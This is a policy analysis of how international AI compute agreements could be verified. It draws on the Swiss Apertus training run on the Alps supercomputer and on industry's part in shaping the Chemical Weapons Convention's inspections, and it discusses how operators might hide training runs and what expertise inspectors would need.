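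Baker and colleagues put the same calculation in terms of chip time:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

The cluster had 7.2 million chip-hours that month. If the inspector assumes 40% utilisation, the declared run accounts for only 5.4 million of them, and the operator has to explain the other 1.8 million. The formula is simple, but the inspector needs a basis for the assumed utilisation. Baker and colleagues say utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the kind of work, the hardware and the software. They find no simple way to work out a chip's utilisation rate, even from physical measurements.

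Repeating a sample of the run in a sealed room with a few racks of computers can show that a piece of the training is genuine, but not how fast 10,000 chips should have done it, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time exchanging data and waiting for each other.

Baker and colleagues suggest starting from rates that others have achieved on similar work and similar clusters, then refining the estimate with a theoretical model of the job. They also want the inspector to assume a high rate, because otherwise an operator could secretly improve its software and use the time saved for a forbidden run. But assuming a high rate makes honest operators with mediocre engineers look guilty. They suggest that the inspecting side help such operators reach the assumed rate, perhaps with financial compensation, though they recognise that this would transfer technology. The inspectors would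 also need to know how to speed up someone else's training, which is about the most demanding form of the skill. Baker and colleagues presume that the expertise for reaching high rates is in AI companies.

A gap of exactly this size could also have an innocent explanation. The rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token, two of them for the prediction. To work out the corrections, the chips need intermediate results from the prediction, which take up a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again when needed. If they repeat the entire prediction, the total rises from six operations to eight, and a run that uses 30% of the chips' capacity by the usual count actually uses 40%. An inspector with very good power measurements might see chips working at 40%, find that the declared work accounts for only 30%, and suspect a hidden job. Somebody who had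 trained a model of that size on similar chips would know whether the run needed to free up that memory, and would ask whether the developer had repeated the prediction before raising an alarm.

### What the Swiss learned from Apertus

Apertus is a family of language models that two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released in September 2025. Its developers published not only the models but also the code, the recipes for the data and copies saved during training. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that the larger model has 70 billion parameters and that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips of Alps, the centre's supercomputer. By the rule of thumb this takes

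6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Their own, more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴. The two figures probably differ because the rule of thumb leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another.

At full scale, each chip processed 723 tokens per second, so 4,096 chips would process 15 trillion tokens in about 59 days. Yet Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider 90 days realistic, even for a team that has already set everything up. If each chip's peak is rounded to 10¹⁵ operations per second, utilisation was about 32% while the run was going well and would average about 21% over the 90 days.

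Now suppose an inspector had relied on the literature. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly reach around 50%. At that rate, Apertus would have needed 3.7 million chip-hours, while 4,096 chips provide 8.8 million in 90 days. The inspector would have concluded that the Swiss had time to train a second, larger Apertus in secret. A careful inspector would look for a more similar cluster to compare with, but there are few obvious examples of a general-purpose supercomputer training a model of this size.

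*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what slowed and interrupted training. In the early runs, speed varied widely even with the same model and settings. Other scientists' use of the same storage system delayed the reading of training data. A feature of the chips' driver software, meant to move data to the faster memory, kept interrupting some of the processors. A networking library put urgent control messages in the same queue as ordinary traffic, where they got stuck. A fault in the Linux operating system, known and fixed in 2022, was still present in the latest version that the centre had validated for Alps, and it crashed machines during long jobs. The main causes were in how the hardware and system software interacted, not in the model.

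A cheating operator might offer any of these as an excuse. An inspector who had dealt with these problems would know what evidence to ask for. If other users slowed the storage system, its logs should show their activity at the same hours. If the driver was at fault, updating it should restore the speed.

Crashes leave patterns too. The team expected a failure every few hours and saved a copy of the model every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full scale. On average, a crash between two saves therefore wastes 12 minutes of work. With a crash every three hours, that comes to about 7% of the time, so an operator that lost a third of the month to crashes would also have to show very slow restarts. The team chose the interval with the Young–Daly formula, in which

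best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × time between failures).

An operator with ten times as many failures would have reason to save checkpoints about three times as often. If its log shows constant crashes but its checkpoint settings suit a cluster that rarely fails, a verifier should ask the operator to explain the mismatch.

Experience from one cluster can also mislead an inspector. An inspector who relied on Meta's record with Llama 3 would expect one interruption every 12 hours on a cluster the size of the Swiss one, and might therefore think the Swiss log was padded. However, the two teams may have counted failures differently.

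Genuine logs also contain small regularities that a forger would have to know about. On Alps, training speed dipped predictably whenever the software cleared unused memory or saved a copy of the model. Meta found that its training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, a result Baker and colleagues cite when discussing the effect of temperature. People who had watched such curves for weeks could spot a fabricated record that was too smooth, though a forger with the same experience could add the dips.

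### What the experience would add to the design of rules

Some of Coles and colleagues' findings are relevant to writing an agreement as well as enforcing it. Alps hosts separate platforms for weather prediction, physics simulations and AI, divided only by software. Staff can move machines between platforms by relabelling and reconfiguring them, and did so to speed up Apertus before a deadline. A treaty that limited the number of chips in a country's "AI cluster" would therefore be easy to evade at a site like this. Anyone who had run such a site would insist on counting every suitable chip in the building, whatever its declared purpose.

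Power limits have a similar weakness. The centre turned on a setting that shifts electricity from the chips' memory to the parts that calculate, which made training faster within the same power budget. Inspectors who converted electricity into operations at a fixed rate would have underestimated the work done, so a sound rule would have to cover the setting or allow for it in the margin of error.

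In a third episode, researchers preparing the data contacted so many websites at once, partly to check which owners had opted out, that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. An inspector's monitor at the edge of a data centre could easily raise the same false alarm.

These examples show that a training run reveals the kind of facts a verification proposal needs, and that these facts are hard to find by other means. CSCS already ran one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, and its staff had the individual parts working well. Months of sustained training still exposed faults that Coles and colleagues judged artificial tests would hardly have uncovered. The examples don't show that training experience has improved an actual verification proposal. Nobody at CSCS was designing one, and any competent data-centre manager might have thought of the label problem.

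Most of the knowledge an inspector would need to judge lost time, though, was with the people who kept the machines running. The Apertus report credits 12 people with training the large models and 16 with the infrastructure, and no name is on both lists. All but one of the 16 worked at CSCS. The two groups cooperated closely, and when the researchers' new mathematical function stopped the software from running, the centre's engineers rewrote the underlying code and made that calculation about 20% faster. A state might acquire the infrastructure group's knowledge by operating a cluster on which somebody else trains a model, but might miss much of it if it trained its own models on rented foreign machines.

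Some of the knowledge came from outside Switzerland. The centre tracked down the network fault with its industry partners, and several driver problems disappeared only with new versions of the software. Employees of Nvidia, which makes the chips, and HPE, which built the computer, co-wrote the paper. A national programme that uses imported chips teaches its staff to diagnose and work around faults but not how the chips are designed, which they would need to know for the steps in the table that depend on trusted hardware.

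The centre is now turning some of its experience into tools. One prototype summarises how close the chips are to their limits, for users who lack the expertise to run a full analysis. An inspector would want something very similar, but this tool was made for researchers who want accurate information about their own jobs. It runs as a wrapper around the user's program, where a dishonest operator could interfere with it. The Apertus engineers also had colleagues who told them what they had changed the day before, whereas inspectors in a rival's data centre would have to discover such changes themselves.

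### Work that resembles something else

A cluster is rarely used for only one run in a month. Before the main training, Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested their design on models with one and three billion parameters, and partly repeated the training of another developer's model to compare results. They also measured performance on groups of 32 to 4,096 chips. Their figure of about 6 million chip-hours for the main run excludes these experiments, as well as failures, downtime and early performance problems.

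An operator could try to pass off a forbidden training run as a failed experiment. When developers abandon a run, it is usually because the model's errors have stopped falling or suddenly jumped. Anyone who has had to decide when to give up on a run would find it odd if a supposed failure had used thousands of chips for three weeks while the model's errors fell steadily. Statisticians and network engineers could learn to judge this too, but they would need many real examples of failed runs, which companies seldom publish.

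Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks, is harder to classify. Coles and colleagues note that it requires running several copies of the model at once to produce and evaluate answers, which makes the system much more complex than one for ordinary training.

Chip utilisation also changes when a model generates the text it trains on. Suppose that generating each token takes two operations per parameter at 10% utilisation, and training on it takes six at 40%. These utilisation rates are invented, but generating text one token at a time usually uses a chip inefficiently. Generation then accounts for a quarter of the operations but 57% of the chip time, and overall utilisation falls to about 23%. An inspector who expected 40% throughout would wrongly conclude that much of the chip time was unaccounted for.

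The bigger risk is missing a violation. Generating practice answers for reinforcement learning uses chips in much the same way as answering customers. An operator could declare that a group of chips only serves a finished model, and pass an inspection that repeats sampled answers, while sending the text to another building as training material. The amount of text is small enough to pass through the taps without standing out. Inspectors who had done reinforcement learning would ask where the requests come from and what happens to the answers, and would want the agreement to cover both.

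### Other national programmes

South Korea's project is more ambitious than the Swiss one. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026), written by two former American diplomats, describes its models as "frontier-scale systems trained and controlled domestically". Chatham House reports that the government announced $75 billion of investment in sovereign AI in June 2025 and that its lead strategist wants control of every part of the system, so that nothing essential depends on a foreign company or state. If the project came close to that goal, South Koreans would learn about chips and networks as well as training, and so gain more of the skills in the table than the Swiss did. South Korean firms already make most of the high-bandwidth memory used to train the largest models.

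Japan's Noetra venture plans a cluster with nearly seven times as many chips as Apertus used. Noetra's models for robotics and industry may need different data and shorter training runs than a chatbot, but its engineers would face the same problems with storage, crashes and networks on a larger scale.

"Sovereign AI" projects do not necessarily build the skills in question, as the Gulf states show. In Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN, a company owned by the state investment fund, is investing heavily in Arabic language models, while the country's wider AI infrastructure depends strongly on Chinese suppliers, according to Chatham House. The United Arab Emirates is to host a large data centre for OpenAI. If local engineers operate it, they may learn to run a cluster under heavy load, which the Swiss case suggests is a valuable part of the skill. If OpenAI and its partners operate it, the country will mainly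 gain a building and experience of guarding it and supplying it with power.

### How far the experience carries

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argues for a joint project among such economies. It reports that the United States had nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, while China had 15% and Europe 5%. The companies that train the most advanced models seldom publish how much compute they use, so their hardware is safer to compare. Coles and colleagues mention announced data centres on the scale of 100,000 chips. If one of these used chips like those in Alps and ran as efficiently as the Apertus training run for the same 90 days, it would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 24 times as many as Apertus took. Newer chips are faster, so the real gap is probably wider.

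The Swiss engineers' experience suggests that lessons from smaller training jobs don't always hold for larger ones. A fault in one piece of Nvidia's software occasionally crashed small jobs at the start, but almost always crashed large ones. Loading the program files took negligible time until thousands of chips did it at once. At 4,096 chips, the team had to change how it divided the model among them. A cluster of 100,000 chips would presumably bring problems that nobody in Switzerland has met, and an inspector from there might mistake a genuine problem for an excuse.

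Experience from a national programme applies surprisingly well to smaller violations. Apertus was about as large as the smallest activities that Baker and colleagues want to detect, and as the hidden sites that worry Scher and Thiergart. Running a medium-sized programme is therefore good preparation for recognising a violation of similar size and estimating what a cheat could achieve with it. This may be more useful than experience with giant sites once an agreement is in force, because everybody will be watching those.

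A government can fund model building without its own staff learning anything from it. The engineers who built Apertus worked for universities and a national centre, which a ministry could ask for help. In South Korea and Japan, companies do most of the work and will own most of the know-how. They may also run the data centres that foreign inspectors would want to visit, which would give them an interest in how strict the rules are. A government could require these companies to share what they learn, but it would have to write that into the contracts at the start.

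Expertise can also be lost when people leave. Only 12 people are credited with training the Swiss models, so if three or four left, much of the experience would go with them. The OECD essay counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. This overstates the expertise available to smaller states, because it includes people who grew up in those countries but now work for companies in, for example, California. Tools and written procedures preserve some of the knowledge, but if the theory of tacit knowledge is right, they won't preserve the judgement about when to distrust the tools.

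Even a stable team's knowledge would go out of date. Several of the faults that took the Swiss so much effort were gone a few driver versions later, and remembering them is useful mainly as practice for finding new ones. Methods also change. Apertus is a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many newer models send each token to only a few specialised parts, called experts. For these models, the rule of thumb has to count only the parameters in use, and the *AViD Workshop 2026* report lists the choice of experts as one reason why repeated calculations fail to match. Engineers who had trained only dense models would have to learn this before they could inspect a model of the newer type.

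In September 2025, the Swiss programme's developers listed reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers as future work. By April 2026, according to Coles and colleagues, the centre was supporting large-scale reinforcement learning on Alps. A state that trained one model for prestige and then stopped would soon fall behind, so the cost of maintaining the expertise is closer to that of a standing programme than of a single training run.

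The need for this expertise may also shrink. At the May workshop, researchers from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed using zero-knowledge proofs to show how much computation went into a training run. If that became practical, inspectors could check the declared amount mathematically. They would still need to know what rate of computation the cluster could have reached to decide whether the declared run accounts for all the chip-hours.

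## How did the chemical industry shape the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. To check compliance, an international agency in The Hague sends inspectors into ordinary private factories, which no earlier arms control treaty had done on this scale. Diplomats in Geneva agreed the outline of a joint text in 1984 and finished it in 1992, and the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997. During the last five years of the talks, companies that would be inspected advised the negotiators. Their involvement is the closest precedent for the idea that people who build something are good at designing inspections of it.

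### Why the treaty had to reach private factories

Both sides used phosgene gas as a weapon in the First World War, and today manufacturers use it to make plastics and pesticides. Many precursors (chemicals used to make other chemicals) can also go into either a useful product or a weapon, and sometimes the same equipment can make both. The treaty could not ban every dangerous chemical without shutting down a good part of the industry, but if it had covered only weapons depots, a state could have cheated by making weapons in a pesticide plant. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, concluded that states would trust the treaty only if inspectors could visit any one of tens of thousands of plants worldwide.

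Nuclear inspections were only a partial model for chemical ones. Greco (1991) pointed out in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that nuclear inspectors account for just three substances, plutonium, thorium and uranium, which are easier to detect because they are radioactive. Chemical inspectors would have to deal with a very large number of substances and a wide range of sophisticated equipment. They would also have to verify that a plant with legal equipment had not recently made something prohibited.

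Negotiators had no agreed standard for how good the checks had to be. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks published by the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that they wanted to catch any violation big enough to matter militarily but could not agree on how big that was. The answer depended on a country's location, its enemies and how useful it thought chemical weapons were.

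### How companies joined the talks

Governments had settled the main political question, whether to allow inspections on request with no right of refusal, before industry took much part. The United States proposed such inspections in 1984, and the Soviet Union rejected them as too intrusive. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted them in principle. On 12 October that year, the board of the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 90% of American chemical manufacturing, announced its support for the planned treaty.

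Bernauer writes that industry became interested late because the pace of the talks had suddenly brought a treaty within reach. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, also considers political change in the Soviet Union the decisive influence on the outcome. The companies' knowledge therefore can't explain why the treaty has inspections, though it may explain some of what the inspectors do.

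The American association's support came with conditions. It urged its government to press for protection of business secrets, opposed any expansion of the planned factory checks, and argued that no routine system could be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions. Most of them offered advice on the rules for visits, protecting secrets during them, methods of reporting data, and the staff of the future agency.

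Experts from American, Canadian, Western European and Japanese companies met in Switzerland in 1987, 1988 and 1989. In June 1989 the national associations, now including Australia's, spent five days meeting with each other and with the delegations in Geneva. Pugwash, an international network of scientists concerned with arms control, gave them another place to talk to diplomats.

The largest meeting took place in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989, with 66 states and many company representatives. Australia and the United States had originally proposed a conference on the trade in weapons ingredients. Many developing countries suspected that this meant export controls, which they considered discriminatory, so the organisers made support for the treaty the theme instead. Delegates and companies discussed inspection procedures, business secrets, the destruction of old stocks and the structure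 of the new agency.

At the end, the world's chemical industry made its first collective promise to work with governments towards a complete ban, and announced a permanent forum in Geneva to give practical advice. The American association described a voluntary scheme in which 175 firms would report suspicious orders to the government. Bernauer expected industry's support to help with ratification as well as with the text, by preventing opposition in national parliaments. This help was political, so a government without chemists could have valued it just as much.

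The industry's technical contribution continued after Canberra. In June 1991, according to Greco, its main associations gave the delegations joint proposals for verifying that factories were not making weapons.

### The trial inspections

In its *Systems study international verification organisation* (October 1987), Canada tried to work out what skills, staff and resources an inspection agency would need. The resources were the hardest to estimate, and Canada concluded that estimating them would require trial inspections at existing facilities. A trial inspection is a rehearsal at a working site to test rules before governments agree to them.

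Papers that governments sent to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva record at least eight trials by mid-1992, and there were probably more. Australia (1989) submitted a 23-page report on one that April. In early 1991 the conference received a report on a trial in New Zealand and another on two joint practice "challenge inspections", which are visits that one state demands because it suspects another of cheating. The conference's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists papers on a second Swiss trial, another Australian one and a Spanish rehearsal of a challenge inspection. Austria tested a way of identifying which of its factories could make the relevant chemicals. Britain also held trial challenge inspections, and *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) has a chapter on their lessons.

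Delegations disagreed most about factories that made common chemicals of low concern or unlisted chemicals, and the Australian trial reported in February 1992 took place at one of them. On the same day as the trial report, Australia submitted a survey of its own chemical industry. In March it proposed a complete draft treaty, and in May it joined nine other Western delegations in a paper on the disputed factories. An Australian, Ron Morris, chaired the working group on industry inspections.

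Adolf Ritter von Wagner, the German ambassador who chaired the negotiating committee, then had to fill the remaining gaps in the text. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note* (1992) on the draft treaty, von Wagner says the solutions for industry rely largely on Morris's paper of 29 May. He also credits a Swedish ambassador, a paper by twelve developing countries and many private consultations. Australia had rehearsed the disputed kind of inspection, knew what its own factories made and chaired the group that dealt with them, so the trial plausibly influenced the rules. But von Wagner does not mention the trial, and an able chairman might have reached the same compromise without a trial.

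### What happens during a visit

Current practice suggests what a rehearsal has to test. ASNO's *Chemical Weapons Inspection*, a guide from the Australian government office that handles these visits, describes how officials and the company divide the work. The agency in The Hague chooses a site from those Australia has declared. Usually two officials escort the inspectors, and they need to know the treaty. The company's staff have to explain the plant. They give the opening briefing, lead the tour, open the relevant parts of the plant and its production records, and answer questions.

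Suppose a factory makes a pesticide ingredient from a listed precursor. Over the year it bought 300 tonnes of the precursor and had 20 tonnes left, so it used 280. It made 450 tonnes of product and says each tonne takes 0.6 tonnes of precursor. That accounts for 270 tonnes, and the remaining 10 could be waste. But if a well-run plant needs only 0.5 tonnes, the declared production accounts for only 225 tonnes, and 55 tonnes are unaccounted for.

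These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same as the one for a month of computing in the previous section. The plant's yield corresponds to utilisation, and somebody who has run a similar process can better judge whether a reported 0.6 is accurate, a careless error or a lie. The inspector needs to know the yield, but the company may not want to reveal it, because competitors could use it to work out what the product costs to make.

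Modern plants sharpen this conflict. A central control room records what went into each vessel and at what temperature and pressure. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2008 paper by the International Council of Chemical Associations, notes that these records can demonstrate which reactions took place. They can also reveal the process, since engineers designed the displays to show everything. The council adds that reading the records takes a high degree of expertise and suggests that inspectors might need training. Inspectors who can't read the records have to accept the plant manager's summary.

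### Which rules came out of this

The June 1992 draft sorted factories by how close their products were to a weapon. It had three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a fourth category for everything else of interest. The final treaty kept this structure.

| Category | Commercial use | Who declares | How inspectors treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents | Very little | The few permitted producers | Under separate, very strict rules |
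| Schedule 2: mostly precursors | Some | Producers, processors and users above a threshold | First visits, follow-up visits and agreements for individual facilities |
| Schedule 3: mostly precursors made in bulk | Wide | Producers above a threshold | Access largely limited to the plant itself |
| Other organic chemicals | Very wide | Sites making over 200 tonnes a year, or with a plant making over 30 tonnes of a compound that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | No visits until the fourth year, then mainly to plants in the 30-tonne group |

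The threshold in the last row is lower because a plant that handles phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine is closer to being able to make a weapon. Nerve agents such as sarin contain phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. An agreement that counted only tonnes would have treated such a plant like any other. But any competent chemist could have suggested the lower threshold, and a chemist from a weapons laboratory would have thought of it first.

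The thresholds look more negotiated than calculated. A site with seven plants, each making 25 tonnes a year of a different fluorine compound, would declare nothing, because no plant passes 30 tonnes and the total is only 175. In the Conference on Disarmament note, von Wagner calls the Schedule 2 thresholds agreed figures and places those that trigger Schedule 3 inspections near the high end of the range under discussion. He doesn't derive any of them from the amount of poison an army would need, and according to Bernauer, nobody could have.

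Another rule more clearly reflects knowledge of how factories are laid out. The draft requires declarations for the "plant site", meaning the whole complex, and inspections of the "plant", a smaller unit within it. Companies therefore don't have to list every building, and inspectors don't enter unrelated ones. Switzerland and Sweden had submitted a paper called "Anatomy of a chemical plant site" less than four weeks before the draft appeared. Von Wagner recalls that the apparently technical distinction between site and plant had led to some of the most stubborn political disputes, because it determined how much of a company's property foreigners could see.

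The chemical associations' council, an interested party, says it contributed to the treaty's annex on confidentiality, which protects business secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment says the treaty's protections also include advance notice of visits, limits on their length and the right to negotiate an agreement for each facility. All of these match what the companies had asked for since 1987.

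The chemical industry had less influence on managed access, which has a military history. Managed access lets a state facing a challenge inspection restrict what inspectors see if it has unrelated secrets to protect, but the state must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying with the treaty. Britain had earlier proposed that a challenged state could offer alternatives to full access, such as letting inspectors watch from outside or take samples around the site. Greco describes similar techniques in treaties on missiles and conventional forces. Under the missile treaty, an inspected state could keep an object covered but had to show that it was not a banned missile, for instance by partly uncovering, weighing or measuring it. Under the treaty on conventional forces, escorts could refuse to open a container with any dimension under two metres, presumably because it would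 be too small to hold a tank.

The time limits for challenge inspections were also mainly a matter for governments. Some delegations wanted to give the inspected state a few hours to prepare, others 72 or 144 hours, and there was talk of six months. The draft allows up to 48 hours in a normal case and up to 120 if the state has other secrets to protect. The agency's executive council has 12 hours to stop a clearly abusive inspection, which requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members. A trial can help engineers work out how long it takes to clean out a reactor, but a government that fears for its military bases will still want more time, whatever the engineers conclude.

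### Companies, weapons programmes and laboratories

Delegations and conference officials submitted all the papers listed for the final year, so any advice from a company reached the record through a government. This makes industry's influence hard to trace, but the list does show where much of the other knowledge came from.

Weapons programmes supplied most of what negotiators learned about destroying chemical weapons. The United States reported on its experience at Rocky Mountain Arsenal in Colorado and on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. The Soviet Union sent three papers on destruction, and Britain and Italy described how they had disposed of their own stocks. In October 1987, at its Shikhany military site, the Soviet Union showed about 130 representatives of 51 states its standard chemical munitions and a mobile installation for destroying them. Some visitors suspected that it had not shown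 everything. Pesticide companies could not have provided this information, and states that had never had chemical weapons had to learn it from states that had.

Government and university scientists worked on detection. In the final year, Norway submitted procedures for taking and handling samples, and Poland submitted a method of preparing them. Austria submitted advice on laboratory equipment, and the Netherlands submitted a way of finding traces of mustard gas in people exposed to it. Finland ran tests in which laboratories compared their results, as part of a programme covered in a later section.

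Companies knew most about ordinary production, including how a factory keeps its records, which areas are dangerous to enter, what a visit costs and which details a competitor would pay for. This knowledge was essential for inspecting factories but of little use for inspecting an arsenal. To design the whole treaty, a state needed all three kinds of knowledge, and only the largest military powers had them all domestically.

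### Did a large industry give a state more influence?

The draft convention gave each region a number of seats on the inspection agency's 40-member executive council and reserved some of them, "as a rule", for the states with the most significant chemical industry in that region. Von Wagner argued that these states would bear much of the burden and that the council could not work well without them. They got the seats because inspectors would visit them often, and their diplomats did not need to know any chemistry.

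Their influence on the text is less clear. The ten Western delegations that wrote jointly about the disputed factories included the United States, Germany and Japan, all with very large chemical industries. But the June 1992 proposals of the twelve developing countries were, in von Wagner's words, the essence of the Schedule 3 rules, which exempt companies that only use the listed chemicals. Those twelve included China and India but also Kenya, Sri Lanka and Zaire, which had no comparable industry.

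Australia had a much smaller chemical industry than Germany or Japan, but it hosted the conference, ran trial inspections, surveyed its factories, wrote a full draft of the treaty and chaired the working group. Having some factories probably helped, since a country can't easily run a trial inspection without a site. Beyond that, Australia's influence seems to have come from years of work by officials who wanted the treaty. Comparing countries' influence with the tonnes of chemicals they produced would miss the officials' work. It would also confuse the effect of industry with that of wealth, since most of the large producers were rich countries with big delegations.

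### What companies stood to gain

Trade is one likely reason companies supported the treaty, even though it would take time and money and put some of their secrets at risk. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that the United States might eventually relax its export controls towards countries that joined, which would give American companies a strong incentive to support the treaty. At Canberra the industry called for free exchange of chemicals and technology, a position it shared with most developing countries. The draft's preamble then declared a desire to promote free trade in chemicals.

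A universal treaty would also put foreign competitors under the same rules. In its 2008 paper, the world council stresses this "level playing field" and complains that countries apply the rules unevenly. For example, some states require declarations for mixtures containing any amount of a listed chemical, while others exempt mixtures containing up to 80% of it.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the reports would add only marginally to the burden on large firms but would burden small ones more. The industry associations represented most of the industry's output, but presumably did not represent every firm equally. Experts who advise on what is practicable usually judge by what their own organizations could manage.

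Industry's interests also limited how ambitious the checks became. The American association had argued in 1987 that a foolproof routine system was impossible. The 1992 draft describes routine visits as a way to build confidence, with goals that are deliberately not "excessively ambitious". In 2008 the council insisted that routine visits were not meant to detect violations, and that a state with suspicions should request a challenge inspection. It also saw many unsolved problems with taking samples in factories but did not consider them urgent. These positions may be reasonable on engineering grounds, but they also reduce the burden on companies.

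The Office of Technology Assessment expected governments to be reluctant to "waste" a challenge inspection on a declared factory. If routine visits don't look for violations and challenge inspections go elsewhere, cheating at a declared plant is less likely to be caught than you would expect from the number of visits. A state that depended entirely on its companies for advice might not hear about this weakness.

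### The espionage debate

When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1997, opponents warned that inspections would become a cover for industrial espionage. The fear had some basis, because inspection teams would include citizens of rival countries, and a trained chemist can learn a lot from the arrangement of pipes in a plant. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April, five days before it entered into force.

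The Office of Technology Assessment had examined the danger four years earlier. It thought the loss would depend on how often inspectors came, what they already knew, whether they meant to steal and whether anyone would pay for what they took. Spies had many other ways into a company, so inspections might increase the threat only slightly. The office recommended that companies cover sensitive equipment and plan visits in advance, and that the government help them with mock inspections. Inspectors need expertise to do their job, but the same expertise would help them steal secrets from what they see, such as a control-room screen.

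As of 2008, the chemical associations' council had reported no major problems with how the agency protected business secrets. This is fairly good evidence that the protection worked, because the council had strong reason to complain if its members had lost valuable information, though a company may never find out what an inspector remembered. Greco found that nuclear inspectors had a similar record, with few alleged cases of misconduct and none very significant. He was more worried that an agency would keep so much secret that nobody could tell whether the treaty works.

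### Expertise without a shared interest

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added them, but the talks ended in 2001 without agreement. Drug companies know their production plants as well as chemical companies know theirs, so such expertise alone is evidently not enough to produce an agreement on inspections. Blaming the companies for the failure would require evidence of what they told their governments and how much influence it had.

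The European treaty on conventional forces is a clearer example of conflicting interests. According to Greco, the United States wanted to monitor the production of tanks and other weapons covered by the treaty, but Britain and France refused. Inspectors would have had access to British and French factories, but not to factories in North America or east of the Urals. The United States had itself rejected more intrusive inspections of missile factories on grounds of national security. All three countries were expert at building these weapons and understood well what an inspector might learn from a visit.

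Even on chemical weapons, the American position changed once inspections became likely. In 1984, the United States had proposed challenge inspections without a right of refusal. By 1991, Greco saw growing support in the administration for a limited right of refusal, mainly to protect military secrets. American engineers still knew how to design inspections, but once the Soviet Union had agreed, the government had to consider seriously that foreign inspectors might come to its own bases.

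### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI agreement would have much in common with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors would again visit private sites that mostly do lawful work, and would need figures, such as utilisation, that the operators regard as commercial secrets. Cheats would again be tempted to divide their work into pieces just below the thresholds. The people who know how a site works would mostly be employees of the companies under inspection.

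Rules based on their knowledge can also become outdated. The chemical treaty is based on the assumption that somebody controls the whole of each plant site. By 2008, the council was describing industrial parks where the manager served several unrelated companies and sometimes had no right to let inspectors into their buildings. Cloud computing already has this problem, because the owner of a data centre often rents the chips to customers and may not know what they are running.

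Chemical companies mostly did not make chemical weapons, and the chemicals under the treaty's strictest rules had hardly any commercial use. The treaty took away almost nothing the companies wanted to sell, so they could support the ban and bargain over the burden of inspections. An agreement to slow down AI, by contrast, would restrict the main product of the companies whose advice it would need. The heads and employees of AI companies who signed the July 2026 letter have endorsed the means of verification in general, as the American chemical association did in 1987. They have not yet had to say which of their data centres inspectors may enter, or what limit on training they would accept.

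The comparison works better for a modest agreement. If states only wanted to confirm that a company was running the model that had passed agreed tests, an honest company would lose little beyond time and some privacy, much like a pesticide maker inspected under the Convention. The more an agreement limits what companies may build, the more cautiously a government should treat the companies' estimates of what inspectors can do.

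A medium-sized national programme could be useful here. The Swiss university teams behind Apertus know how training works, but a limit on the largest models would probably not affect them. In this respect they are more like the chemical companies than like OpenAI or Anthropic. South Korea's consortia, which aim for the frontier, would have more to lose from such a limit, and their government would have more reason to resist one.

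Trial inspections also don't require a treaty. Australia reported its first one more than three years before negotiators finished the Convention's text, when nobody knew whether they would. A government that owns or funds a computing cluster could invite foreign engineers now to search it for a hidden training job, and could publish the results.

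## Can a country design inspections of something it does not build?

Finland had no chemical weapons to give up, but its chemists spent years working out how inspectors could find traces of other countries' weapons. Moss thinks a 1974 meeting of Pugwash's chemical weapons group in Helsinki probably prompted the research, which became a long-term government programme. A team at the University of Helsinki spent its first four years making small quantities of nerve agents and developing methods to identify them, sometimes with instruments it had to devise itself. The first Finnish "Blue Book", published in 1977, was a guide to detecting nerve agents in munitions and in the residue left after an attack. The team later published a database of the substances that warfare agents break down into, so that a laboratory could identify an agent even after it had decayed.

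Finland also tested how well other laboratories could use such methods. Organisers added warfare agents or their decay products to samples of soil, air, water, paint and concrete, along with some irrelevant substances as decoys, and had recognised national laboratories analyse them. The laboratories reported a few agents that weren't there but, according to Moss, never missed one that was. This is good evidence about the laboratory work, but inspectors would still have to take samples from the right places.

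A nerve agent is the same molecule whoever makes it, so the Finns could prepare their own reference samples without knowing how a weapons factory works. But they couldn't find out on their own how long traces last inside such a factory. Britain could learn this from its former experimental production plant at Nancekuke in Cornwall. When the British destroyed the plant, they still found traces of the nerve agent sarin after some twenty years and two steam cleanings.

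### Listening for explosions

Nuclear tests also leave a signal that outsiders can study. Between 1976 and 1996, states without nuclear weapons helped, through the Group of Scientific Experts, to design the seismic network for a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. The treaty's full network connects 321 monitoring stations, according to Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*.

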